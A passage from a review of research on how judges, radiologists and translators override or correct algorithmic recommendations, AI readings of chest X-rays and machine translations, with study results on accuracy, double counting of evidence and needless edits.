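The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar scores. The two groups also had similar experience and political affiliations. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this was the only clear difference among eight characteristics, so it could be a coincidence.

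Angelova and colleagues tested whether the two groups used the algorithm's own information differently by training a model to predict each group's decisions from that information alone. They then estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if judges had followed these predictions. The results were almost identical for the two groups, and slightly worse than the algorithm's. The stronger judges' real decisions were better than their predicted ones, while the weaker judges' were worse. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how they used private information, which helped the stronger judges but added noise to the weaker judges' decisions.

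*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a related result from an earlier study of bail. A model trained to copy judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a model keeps the judges' usual habits but treats similar cases much more consistently.

The court reports suggest where the weaker judges went wrong. These judges were less likely than the stronger ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a strong sign of risk. They were more likely to release defendants who were charged with violence against an adult or whom the court officer had warned about, although both facts predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones put more weight on race, while the stronger ones put more on mental health, drug problems and ability to pay.

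The weaker judges also reacted more to dramatic events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed after such cases. Both estimates are imprecise. Such an arrest provides almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had made the original decision to release. Across all judges, the extra detentions were concentrated among people the algorithm recommended releasing, and misconduct among those released hardly fell.

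Better prediction may explain only part of the stronger judges' advantage. These judges more often required treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or supervision before trial, while weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision change how people behave, some of the advantage comes from what happened after release. The same issue arises in *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole in Georgia. Reoffending fell when officers overrode a risk score to impose stricter supervision, but the supervision itself may have caused the improvement, whether or not the officers had chosen the right people.

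### When following the recommendation protects the judge

A recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing the judge's view of the risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in Kentucky. Judges there set bail by phone in a few minutes, after a court employee had described the case. The employee could also tell them whether a checklist rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law introduced a recommendation that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

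The recommendation affected judges' decisions even though the risk ratings were already available, which suggests that it did more than inform them about risk. Albright used data on about 131,000 cases to compare defendants just below the high-risk cutoff with those just above it. Those just below were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail before the law and 12.7 points more likely afterwards, an increase of 6.2 points. Some of this increase may have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the ratings. Albright estimates that judges had previously used them in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she attributes between 4.6 and 6.2 points to the recommendation itself. For these marginal cases, that is a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions, relative to the 16% of defendants just above the cutoff who avoided money bail.

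Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for being wrong. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the mistake, and the judge may lose an election over it. If a judge detains someone who would have behaved well, nobody can prove it, so the missing outcomes that make overrides hard to study also protect judges who detain too many people. A lenient recommendation reduces the judge's risk in releasing someone, because the judge can say that the legislature advised it.

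The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may have done what the legislature asked, or found it easier not to give a reason for overriding. Albright also measured whether decisions became more lenient, not more accurate. Related evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), in which Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little, so overriding less under public pressure didn't improve their decisions.

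Albright suggests that fear of blame could also explain why judges release fewer people after hearing about a violent crime. They may expect closer scrutiny and protect themselves, even if they don't believe the next defendant is more dangerous.

### Could the judges have other aims?

A judge who does badly at limiting misconduct may not be bad at predicting it, because the judge may also care about blame or other things. For example, a judge might knowingly release a riskier defendant who has young children to look after. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. It is less serious for bail than for sentencing, where judges can legitimately consider punishment and deterrence. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge there who pursued other aims would still be failing at the legal task, but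 better predictions would not fix that.

The researchers tested several versions of this objection. To allow for the possibility that judges cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates, they looked at each type of misconduct separately and found similar results. They also weighted offences by their cost to society, and 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be racially fairer, so the weaker judges did not seem to be giving up accuracy for fairness. The judges also did not seem to be favouring particular kinds of defendant, since at least 74% did worse than the algorithm within every group the researchers examined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

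These tests rule out the simplest alternatives, but they could miss an aim that affects decisions within those groups, such as keeping parents at home or avoiding cases likely to reach the newspapers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe another analysis by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that makes weaker assumptions about what judges want. It found that at least 20% of judges in its data made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This measures something different from the 90% figure, but it suggests that other aims cannot explain all the poor decisions.

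A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the algorithm. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation, which was either cash bail or release without a deposit. Randomisation partly solves the problem of missing outcomes. About the same share of people in each set of cases would offend if released, so if fewer released people offend in one set, the judge must have imposed cash bail on more of the people who would have offended. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of cases without seeing it and 25% after seeing it, but seeing it did not make decisions more accurate. Automatically following the recommendations would have been less accurate than the judge's own decisions, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on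 more people who would not have offended.

The two studies used different algorithms and made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Wisconsin recommendations as they stood. In cases where the judge did not see them, the recommendations called for cash bail about 36% of the time, while the judge required it 25% of the time. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. An algorithm can rank people well and still have a cutoff that is too strict. A judge who corrects only the cutoff would improve on the recommendations in the first comparison but would do no better than the algorithm in the second.

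## Radiologists revising AI readings of chest X-rays

Research on X-rays mostly avoids the missing outcomes that complicate research on bail, because experts can judge every X-ray in a collection, whatever the first radiologist decided. Researchers can also show the same X-ray to readers with and without an AI's reading. But the right answer is often uncertain, because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, patients may get it only if a radiologist has already seen something suspicious. Researchers therefore often measure accuracy against expert opinion.

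In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first released in 2023, latest version August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability of various conditions and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area that may be fluid, pus or blood in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

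The radiologists saw X-rays alone, with the AI's probability for each condition, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image, so the history gave the radiologists information the AI lacked. When shown the AI's probability, they gave their own final probability rather than editing the AI's directly.

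Most of the radiologists (159) read X-rays from 60 patients each, 15 patients under each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's output. The remaining 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. In these two smaller groups, the researchers could see how a radiologist's judgment of the same X-ray changed between conditions.

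Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, set the reference standard by assessing all 324 patients from the X-ray and medical history. A condition counted as present if the average probability they assigned it was above 50%. The main results held under other definitions, including one limited to cases where the specialists' verdict was clear.

### No average gain from seeing the AI

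The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a common measure of ranking, the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher probability than a patient without it. A formula that combined the AI's probability with the radiologist's scored 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their answers came no closer on average to the specialists' standard. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%, or a little under 1 percentage point. That figure may overstate the history's value, because the specialists had seen it too.

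On average, the gains and losses from showing radiologists the AI's probability cancelled out. Seeing it made them more accurate when it was below 20%, but less accurate when it was in the middle range, where they also made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Few X-rays had a very high AI probability, so the results show little about those cases. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own, but worsened the performance of those who were already confident that a condition was absent.

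In these results, the case for correction looks no stronger when radiologists' revised readings are compared with the AI's raw output. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, but they did best without seeing its answer.

### Two mistakes in weighing the evidence

Agarwal and colleagues infer that radiologists made two mistakes when they combined the AI's evidence with their own. Both are easiest to explain using odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not.

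Suppose that 20% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 0.25. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability at 30%, or odds of 0.43. The AI, whose probabilities are well calibrated, gives 40%, or odds of 0.67. The AI's evidence therefore multiplies the odds by 2.67, from 0.25 to 0.67. If this evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the radiologist should multiply 0.43 by 2.67, which gives odds of 1.14 and a probability of 53%. This is higher than either reading because both readings were already above 20%, so each adds separate evidence for the condition.

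To estimate what radiologists actually do, the researchers fitted this equation to their answers:

log(odds with AI) = b·log(AI's multiplier) + d·log(radiologist's own odds)

Here b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d is the weight on the radiologist's own reading. Both would be 1 for someone who combined independent evidence correctly. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologist in the example would answer 38% instead of 53%. The low weight on the AI is close to what Kong and colleagues found among online workers.

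The AI made some readings worse because radiologists treated its evidence as independent of their own, though both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow leads a radiologist to estimate 30%, and the AI estimates 40% from that shadow alone, the AI has added no information and the right answer is still 30%. A radiologist who moves to 38% has counted the shadow twice. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who made only that mistake would move in the right direction, only not far enough, and would still benefit.

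The AI's answer may even be a reason to lower the probability. If the AI usually gives about 50% to X-rays that this radiologist rates at 30%, then 40% is lower than expected, and the right answer may be below 30%. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by comparing the change that ignores this overlap with the correct one:

| Change that ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Effect of seeing the AI on the average miss |
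|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too large | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, too large | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The large gain in a quarter of readings roughly cancels the smaller losses in the rest.

The researchers inferred the two mistakes from a statistical model that they had not registered in advance. But the model fits the data much better than versions in which radiologists allow for the overlap. Radiologists also lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, which doesn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists only raise their estimates, perhaps because they fear being sued for missing something.

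Radiologists may give AI readings so little weight because they distrust the ones that contradict their own. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used an AI tool for detecting brain haemorrhages. Half trusted the tool when it agreed with their own reading, but only 3.1% trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, which is the only time it could correct a mistake.

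### Dividing cases between the AI and radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated whether the AI or a radiologist should judge each X-ray for airspace opacity, given the AI's probability and a cost of $10 for the radiologist's time. If missing a case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost all cases. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should decide about half, mostly without seeing the AI's answer. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be worth showing them the AI's answer and consulting them far more often.

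The Radiological Society of North America article *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a similar proposal from Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment. The calculation depends on the AI, though, and CheXpert is old. A more accurate model would change which cases are worth a radiologist's time. The experiment also provides little evidence on whether long practice or better training would teach radiologists to combine the evidence properly.

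In the main analysis, 48% of radiologists improved with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for what those who improved had in common, using data from all 227 radiologists on 15 findings. A reading counted as right if it was on the same side of 50% as the specialists' average. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, or about five fewer errors per 1,000 readings. In the main analysis, only 73% of treatment and follow-up decisions matched the standard. Martin's figures are probably higher because they include specific findings, such as rib fractures, that most patients don't have.

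Less accurate radiologists, who had more errors to fix, gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy also gained more. For example, someone who is right 90% of the time but 97% confident on average has a gap of 7 points. A gap one standard deviation smaller went with an extra gain of about half a percentage point. This may be because people who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to listen to the AI. The link was weaker under some other measures of confidence, so it is only suggestive.

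### Testing whether radiologists add information

A radiologist can be less accurate than an AI overall and still notice things that it misses. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a way to find out. If two patients had identical X-rays and a doctor could reliably tell which of them was ill, the doctor would have to know something that the X-ray didn't show. In practice no two X-rays are identical, so the method uses X-rays that look the same to the algorithms:

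1. Choose the algorithms to compare with the expert.
2. Sort the cases into groups within which no algorithm's prediction is more than weakly related to who has the condition.
3. Within each group, test whether the expert's judgment is related to who has it.
4. Where it is, use the expert's judgment to predict the outcome for that group. Where it isn't, ignore the expert.

Suppose that several algorithms all flag the same 100 patients as having a collapsed lung, and 60 of them do. The algorithms' outputs don't distinguish those 60 from the other 40, so the best prediction from them is a probability of 60% for every patient, with an average squared error of 0.24. A radiologist then reads the 100 X-rays and diagnoses a collapsed lung in 64 patients, correctly in 48 and wrongly in 16.

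The chance of a collapsed lung is 75% for patients the radiologist calls ill (48 out of 64) and 33% for the rest (12 out of 36). Using these two probabilities instead of 60% for everyone cuts the squared error to 0.20. If the radiologist had been guessing, both probabilities would have been close to 60%, and their opinion would have been useless for this group.

Alur and colleagues prove that a simple linear formula based on the expert's judgment beats every algorithm in the set by at least 4·Cov², minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping. Cov is the covariance between the expert's judgment and the outcome within the group, which measures how much they rise and fall together. In the example, the covariance is 0.48 − 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.096, which guarantees an improvement of about 0.037. The actual improvement is 0.04.

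The researchers applied the method to 500 chest X-rays, comparing three radiologists with eight leading algorithms from a public competition. The majority vote of five other radiologists served as the reference standard. Overall, the three radiologists were no better than the algorithms at detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms flagged the same 148 patients, and within this group the radiologists could still tell some of the healthy patients from the ill ones. From this, the researchers estimate that human judgment can add something for nearly 30% of patients.

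It doesn't follow that radiologists should override the algorithms for those patients. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had atelectasis and 42 did not. Replacing the algorithms' answer with each radiologist's would have had these effects:

| Radiologist | False alarms corrected, out of 42 | Right answers spoiled, out of 106 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| Second | 20 | 29 | −9 |
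| Third | 8 | 7 | +1 |

When one of these radiologists said a flagged patient was healthy, the chance that the radiologist was right was between 41% and 53%. Among all flagged patients, 28% were healthy. The radiologist's opinion is therefore useful evidence and might justify another test, but it is too weak to improve accuracy much if it simply replaces the algorithms' answer.

The radiologists in this test saw only the X-ray, so their extra information came from the image. Alur and colleagues therefore regard their result as a lower bound, since doctors normally know more about the patient. But a better algorithm might find the same signs in the image, and some of the apparent information could be habits that the three radiologists shared with the five who set the standard.

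Agarwal and colleagues found similar evidence in their own data. Among X-rays that the AI rated about equally likely to show a condition, radiologists working without the AI gave higher probabilities to those where the condition was present. They had useful information, but they lost much of its value when they combined it with the AI's.

### Speed and accuracy in newer reader studies

The results of a 2026 study in Munich matched those of the earlier experiment on accuracy but not on speed. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that five radiologists with one to six years' experience read X-rays from 1,200 patients, once alone and once with each of four commercial AI tools. None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. Some combinations of radiologist and tool were less accurate than the radiologist alone at detecting fluid around the lungs and lung nodules,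 because they produced more false positives. Three radiologists read faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four became more confident.

The Munich researchers worried about automation bias. Double counting could also produce extra false positives and unjustified confidence, even when a radiologist checks carefully. The two problems need different remedies, but the number of false positives doesn't show which one caused them.

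In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI slowed radiologists down by 4%. They spent almost three minutes on each patient, partly because they had to enter probabilities for many conditions, so there may have been little time to save on the reading itself. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. All of the saving came from X-rays on which the AI had found nothing. Readers probably looked at these less closely, which is efficient but becomes risky if the AI often misses abnormalities.

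False positives matter especially in screening, where most people are healthy. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026) compared three AI tools with the radiologists who had first read the X-rays for signs of lung cancer. The tools detected more suspected cancers but produced between 65 and 147 false positives per 1,000 examinations, compared with 2 for the radiologists. A radiologist reviewing the AI readings would therefore have many errors to correct. The radiologists' low rate suggests that they could dismiss most of them, but they had read the X-rays without AI and might be less willing to dismiss a spot it had already marked.

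### Does expertise help?

Some of the best results for AI assistance come from inexperienced readers. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes a study in which readers filled in structured reports on bedside chest X-rays, with or without suggestions pre-entered by an AI. The suggestions made readers faster and more accurate, and brought novices up to the level of the more experienced group. This conflicts with the average result from Agarwal and colleagues, but the EMJ article's study had only eight readers, and even the more experienced ones were still in training. Martin's finding that weaker radiologists gain more may explain part of the difference.

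Expertise seems to help people reject bad suggestions. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment in which 10 readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays and other kinds of scan, with suggestions from a language model. GPT-5 was right 76% of the time when given radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o was right 27% of the time when given the images themselves. Readers with more expertise made better use of the suggestions, and readers also used them better when the model was confident, which fits the earlier experiment.

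The models also explained their suggestions, and better explanations made readers more likely to accept a suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. The odds of rejecting a right suggestion fell by 21%, and the odds of accepting a wrong one rose by 71%. In one case, four of five readers accepted the wrong type of tumour after reading the model's persuasive explanation. In another, three of five readers had chosen the wrong diagnosis, and all five chose the right one after reading the explanation. Better explanations therefore lower both the harm rate and the fix rate, so whether they raise overall accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong.

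Experts were less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions. However, Agarwal and colleagues note that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts how much a radiologist gains from AI. Both findings can be true because experts may be better at rejecting the AI's errors but make fewer errors that it could correct.

Radiologists also change how they use an AI as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged, but by the second year only 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none.

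Radiologists may have rejected fewer of the tool's readings because they had learned how much to trust it, or because they had stopped checking it carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too crude a measure to settle the question, since many diagnostic errors are not fatal.

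## Translators correcting machine translation

In post-editing, a translator compares a machine translation with the original text and changes whatever seems wrong. The translator starts from a complete draft, whereas a radiologist who sees an AI's probability still has to form a separate judgment.

Post-editing is hard to score because most sentences have several good translations. An editor can replace one correct phrase with another, which takes time but leaves accuracy unchanged. A sentence may also contain one harmless slip and another that reverses its meaning. Researchers therefore use several measures, which sometimes give conflicting results.

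### How researchers score an edited translation

The most informative method is error annotation, in which trained readers mark each error and rate its severity. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, give no points for a phrase that is acceptable but could be better, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major error that affects comprehension or readability, and 25 for a critical error that makes the content false or unusable. They then calculate

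quality score = 100 − 100 × (total severity points ÷ words in the original text)

For example, one machine translation of a 147-word text had 16 minor errors and five major ones, worth 41 penalty points in total. That is 27.9 points per 100 words, which gives a score of 72.1. A single critical error would have lowered the score by another 17 points, so a few critical errors can determine the score.

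Edit distance takes less work to measure. It is the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the edited version, usually per 100 words. It shows how much an editor changed, but not whether the changes were improvements. Automatic scores estimate quality without human readers. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, while COMET is a neural network trained on people's quality ratings.

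### Subject experts and translators on the same abstracts

Minder and colleagues used these measures to compare two groups who corrected French machine translations of English research abstracts. The abstracts were about natural language processing, the field of computer science that deals with human language, and the commercial systems DeepL, Systran and eTranslation produced the drafts. One group consisted of 16 researchers in the field. The other had only four people. Minder and colleagues call them translators, but recruited them from a mix of translators, linguists, students and professors.

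The researchers annotated 24 drafts that both groups had edited. The average quality score rose from 61.7 to 87.2 with the subject experts and to 77.9 with the translators. The annotators also recorded what happened to individual passages:

| Passage in the draft | What the editor did | Subject experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Repaired it | 255 | 194 |
| Wrong | Changed it, but it was still wrong | 30 | 33 |
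| Wrong | Left it alone | 68 | 131 |
| Right | Made it wrong | 33 | 26 |
| Right | Replaced it with another right version | 99 | 49 |

The experts repaired 255 of 353 faulty passages, a fix rate of 72%. The translators repaired 194 of 358, or 54%. The table doesn't give a harm rate, because it leaves out the correct passages that nobody touched. But both groups repaired between seven and eight passages for each one they spoiled, so correction helped.

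The groups differed mainly in how many errors they noticed. When they changed a faulty passage, the experts got it right 89% of the time and the translators 85%. But the translators left 37% of faulty passages alone, compared with 19% for the experts. Minder and colleagues suggest that the translators may have lacked the knowledge to recognise some errors, or may have followed the usual post-editing advice to change only what is necessary.

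The number of terminology errors gives some support to the first explanation. A general translator can easily accept a plausible French phrase that no specialist would use. The raw translations had between 4.5 and 8.1 terminology errors per text, depending on the system. The translators' versions still had 2.6, while the experts' had 1.6.

Language skill also helped. The translators' versions were more faithful to the meaning of the originals, while omissions were the experts' third most common error. Omissions weren't among the ten most common errors of any of the three translation systems, so the experts probably dropped some content themselves while rewriting.

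The comparison between the groups is less certain than the finding that both improved the drafts. The researchers encouraged the experts to edit their own papers, and an author knows what an unclear sentence was meant to say, which another expert in the field wouldn't. With only four translators, one person can also have a large effect on the average. All the critical errors in the edited texts were in a single text edited by one translator.

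### Needless edits

Almost a quarter of the passages that the experts changed were already right and stayed right, compared with 16% for the translators. Such edits may improve the style slightly or satisfy an author's legitimate preference for a particular wording, but they take time and can introduce errors. When the experts changed a correct passage, they made it wrong in 33 of 132 cases (25%), compared with 26 of 75 (35%) for the translators.

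These new errors did little damage overall because the drafts already had so many, about 15 faulty passages per 150-word abstract. If the experts had fixed the same share of faulty passages and still spoiled 33, editing would have stopped reducing the number of errors once the drafts had fewer than about two faulty passages each. The threshold for the translators is almost the same. Like the formula for right-or-wrong outputs, this calculation treats all errors as equally serious.

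The automatic scores barely reflected the improvement. COMET rose by only 0.8 points after the experts' edits and 0.7 after the translators', on a scale where the raw translations scored about 77. The comparison with the annotators is inexact, because COMET covered all 337 edited versions and they covered only a sample. Similarly, in *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a related automatic score showed no improvement from editing biomedical texts, while professional translators who rated the same texts saw large improvements. A company that relied on these scores could wrongly conclude that its editors were achieving almost nothing.

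### Showing editors where the errors might be

If editors miss errors mainly because they don't notice them, software that highlights suspicious words should help. Sarti and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 42 professional translators. Of these, 24 edited the main set of translations, 12 from English into Italian and 12 into Dutch. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, translated by Meta's NLLB model.

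The researchers first timed the editors on a practice task, then randomly assigned one fast, one average and one slow editor in each language to each of four conditions:

- **No highlights.** Editors saw the plain draft.
- **Highlights from people.** Three other professionals had already edited each draft. The software marked a minor problem where two of them had made a change and a major one where all three had.
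- **Highlights from a trained detector.** XCOMET, a model trained on errors that people had annotated, marked the words it judged to be wrong.
- **Highlights from the translation model's uncertainty.** The researchers ran NLLB repeatedly with random parts of its network switched off, and highlighted words whose probability varied a lot between runs.

They also planted 13 critical errors, such as a swapped number, a wrong acronym and a missing negation. Editors caught 44% of them without highlights, 63% with highlights made by people, and 60% with highlights from either automatic method. Highlights seem to have helped editors catch serious errors, but even with highlights, these professionals missed more than a third of them.

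Editors often missed errors even when they were highlighted. The uncertainty method marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, yet editors using it missed 40% of them. One planted error reversed the meaning of "No significant differences were found." Both automatic methods marked it, but only three of the six editors using the trained detector and two of the six using the uncertainty method caught it. Without highlights, three of six caught it.

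A missing highlight may also lead editors to check less carefully. In one text, the trained detector failed to mark a planted addition. Only three of the six editors using that detector caught it, compared with all six editors who had no highlights. This is consistent with automation bias, but one error and 12 editors are too few to establish it.

The effect on overall quality was inconsistent. Other professionals annotated a sample of 148 passages, and their counts include both errors that editors missed and errors that they introduced:

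| Version | Italian, major errors | Italian, minor errors | Dutch, major errors | Dutch, minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 55 | 95 | 39 | 95 |
| Edited without highlights | 19 | 79 | 24 | 77 |
| Highlights from people | 6 | 38 | 32 | 88 |
| Trained detector | 28 | 71 | 30 | 104 |
| Model's uncertainty | 42 | 77 | 18 | 66 |

Editing reduced major errors in every condition. Highlights from people gave by far the best result in Italian, but in Dutch they were worse than no highlights. The uncertainty method had the opposite pattern. Each edited figure is an average across a group of only three editors, so these differences may reflect the individual editors as much as the highlights.

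Highlights didn't consistently save time either. Sarti and colleagues timed editors with highlights and later without them. Two-thirds were slower with highlights on biomedical texts, some taking up to twice as long, but two-thirds were faster on social media posts, some by up to three times. The researchers suggest that editors often have to check a technical term when they see a highlight in a medical abstract, whereas they can quickly fix an awkward phrase in a post.

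Most editors did not find the highlights useful, and one called them "more of an eye distraction". Most also said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Judging by the results for the planted errors, some of these editors appear to have been mistaken, although an editor who has to dismiss many false alarms may reasonably feel the help isn't worth the trouble.

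One possible improvement is to show a suggested replacement with each highlight, so the editor can see what the suspected error is. van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) study this combination in *Smarter edits?*. Lee, Ahn and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier tool of the same kind in *IntelliCAT*. People using it were 52.9% faster than when translating from scratch. Part of that gain presumably came from having a draft at all, so it doesn't show how much the highlights and suggestions added to ordinary post-editing.

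### Differences between editors

Editing speed depended more on the editor than on which highlights they saw. The researchers' statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it allowed for differences between individual editors and passages, and 41% when it didn't.

Editors also disagreed about how much needed changing, and much of the variation between them is noise. Without highlights, the three Dutch editors changed 2%, 10% and 19% of the characters in the same biomedical abstracts. On the social media posts, they changed 7%, 18% and 32%.

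In both languages and both kinds of text, the fastest editors changed less than the others did, but Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between an editor's speed and how much quality improved. The others' extra changes may therefore not have achieved much. An editor who changes little may be missing errors or leaving good sentences alone. An organisation can't tell which from edit distance, so it would need to annotate a sample of each editor's work or plant some errors.

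### Stronger drafts with fewer errors

Both studies used older translation systems. Minder and colleagues tested specialised neural translation systems rather than large language models, and NLLB dates from 2022. The fix rates in these studies may not apply to the drafts translators now receive.

In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine language models translate literary texts, and another model scored the translations out of 100 based on the number and severity of errors. GPT-5.2 scored 90.0 before any revision, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B scored 64.8. These scores suggest that a strong model leaves an editor with much less to repair, but they aren't comparable with the 61.7 for the research abstracts because the texts and judges were different.

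The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. When Tan and colleagues had models revise the translations, fluency improved far more than accuracy. In a comparison by human judges, 98% preferred the revised versions for fluency, but opinions on how well they conveyed the meaning were much more mixed. A model-revised draft can read smoothly and still misstate the original. To find such an error, an editor has to compare the draft closely with the source rather than look for awkward sentences.

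In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026) asked 20 translation students to correct ChatGPT-4.5's Spanish version of a 127-word German news story about inflation. The students had trouble with errors that read fluently, and they also made needless edits. Of the 132 errors and needless changes the researchers recorded, about 51% were errors by ChatGPT, 21% were errors that students introduced into correct passages, and 28% were changes from one acceptable version to another.

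That is about 67 errors by ChatGPT and 28 introduced by students. Even if the students had fixed all 67, they would have made one passage worse for every 2.4 they fixed. In the study of research abstracts, both groups made only one worse for every seven or eight they fixed. All 132 instances of over-editing came from 12 of the students. The other eight made only correct and necessary changes, so good drafts don't inevitably lead to over-editing. The students had little experience of post-editing and only intermediate German, and professionals might have done much better.

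Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CHORUS*, had 30 licensed translators edit GPT-5.3's translations from English into Chinese. In one condition, the translators could ask a chatbot for help. In the other, they used a tool that gave separate suggestions about accuracy, terminology, style and other aspects of quality. With the tool, they worked 33.8% faster, reported a lower workload and produced translations that scored slightly better on automatic metrics.

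One translator the researchers interviewed before building the tool complained that a chatbot "often rewrites everything at once", which makes it hard to tell what the chatbot has fixed. Separate suggestions make each change easier to check. But the experiment compared two ways of editing and did not measure whether either improved on GPT-5.3's unedited drafts.

Replacing human editors with another model wouldn't prevent needless edits. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human editors changed 52.2% of passages, whereas language models that edited human translations rewrote 87% to 99%. The models also tended to leave overly literal passages alone and rewrite freer ones, the opposite of what the human editors did.

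### Quality and mental effort compared with translating afresh

A translator who improves a poor draft might have produced a better text by translating from scratch. Lesznyák (2026), in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I*, describes a widespread belief that writing a good text is easier than repairing a bad one. However, Sarti and colleagues review research in which post-editing raised translators' productivity in several subject areas without lowering quality.

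The draft can still influence the style of the final text. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) reviews research that found edited translations fall between machine and human translations in style and tend to be more uniform. This resembles anchoring, and it probably matters more for a novel than for an instruction manual. Researchers know less about how editing affects the style of drafts from large language models.

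Post-editing that saves time may not save mental effort. *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation* distinguishes time spent, number of edits and mental effort. Researchers estimate mental effort from pauses in typing, what translators say while thinking aloud, or their eye movements. An editor who stares at a sentence for a minute before changing one word may have worked hard despite the small edit.

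Whether post-editing takes less mental effort than translating afresh seems to depend on the task. *Association Between Machine Translation Post-Editing and Post-Editors' Cognition* (2026), a review of eye-tracking research, describes an English–Chinese study that found post-editing took more effort in identifying translation difficulties, and an English–Dutch study that found the opposite. The languages, the translation systems or the eye-tracking equipment may explain the difference. Sun, Wang and Jia point out in *Direction matters* that researchers have also paid little attention to whether people translate into or out of their native language.

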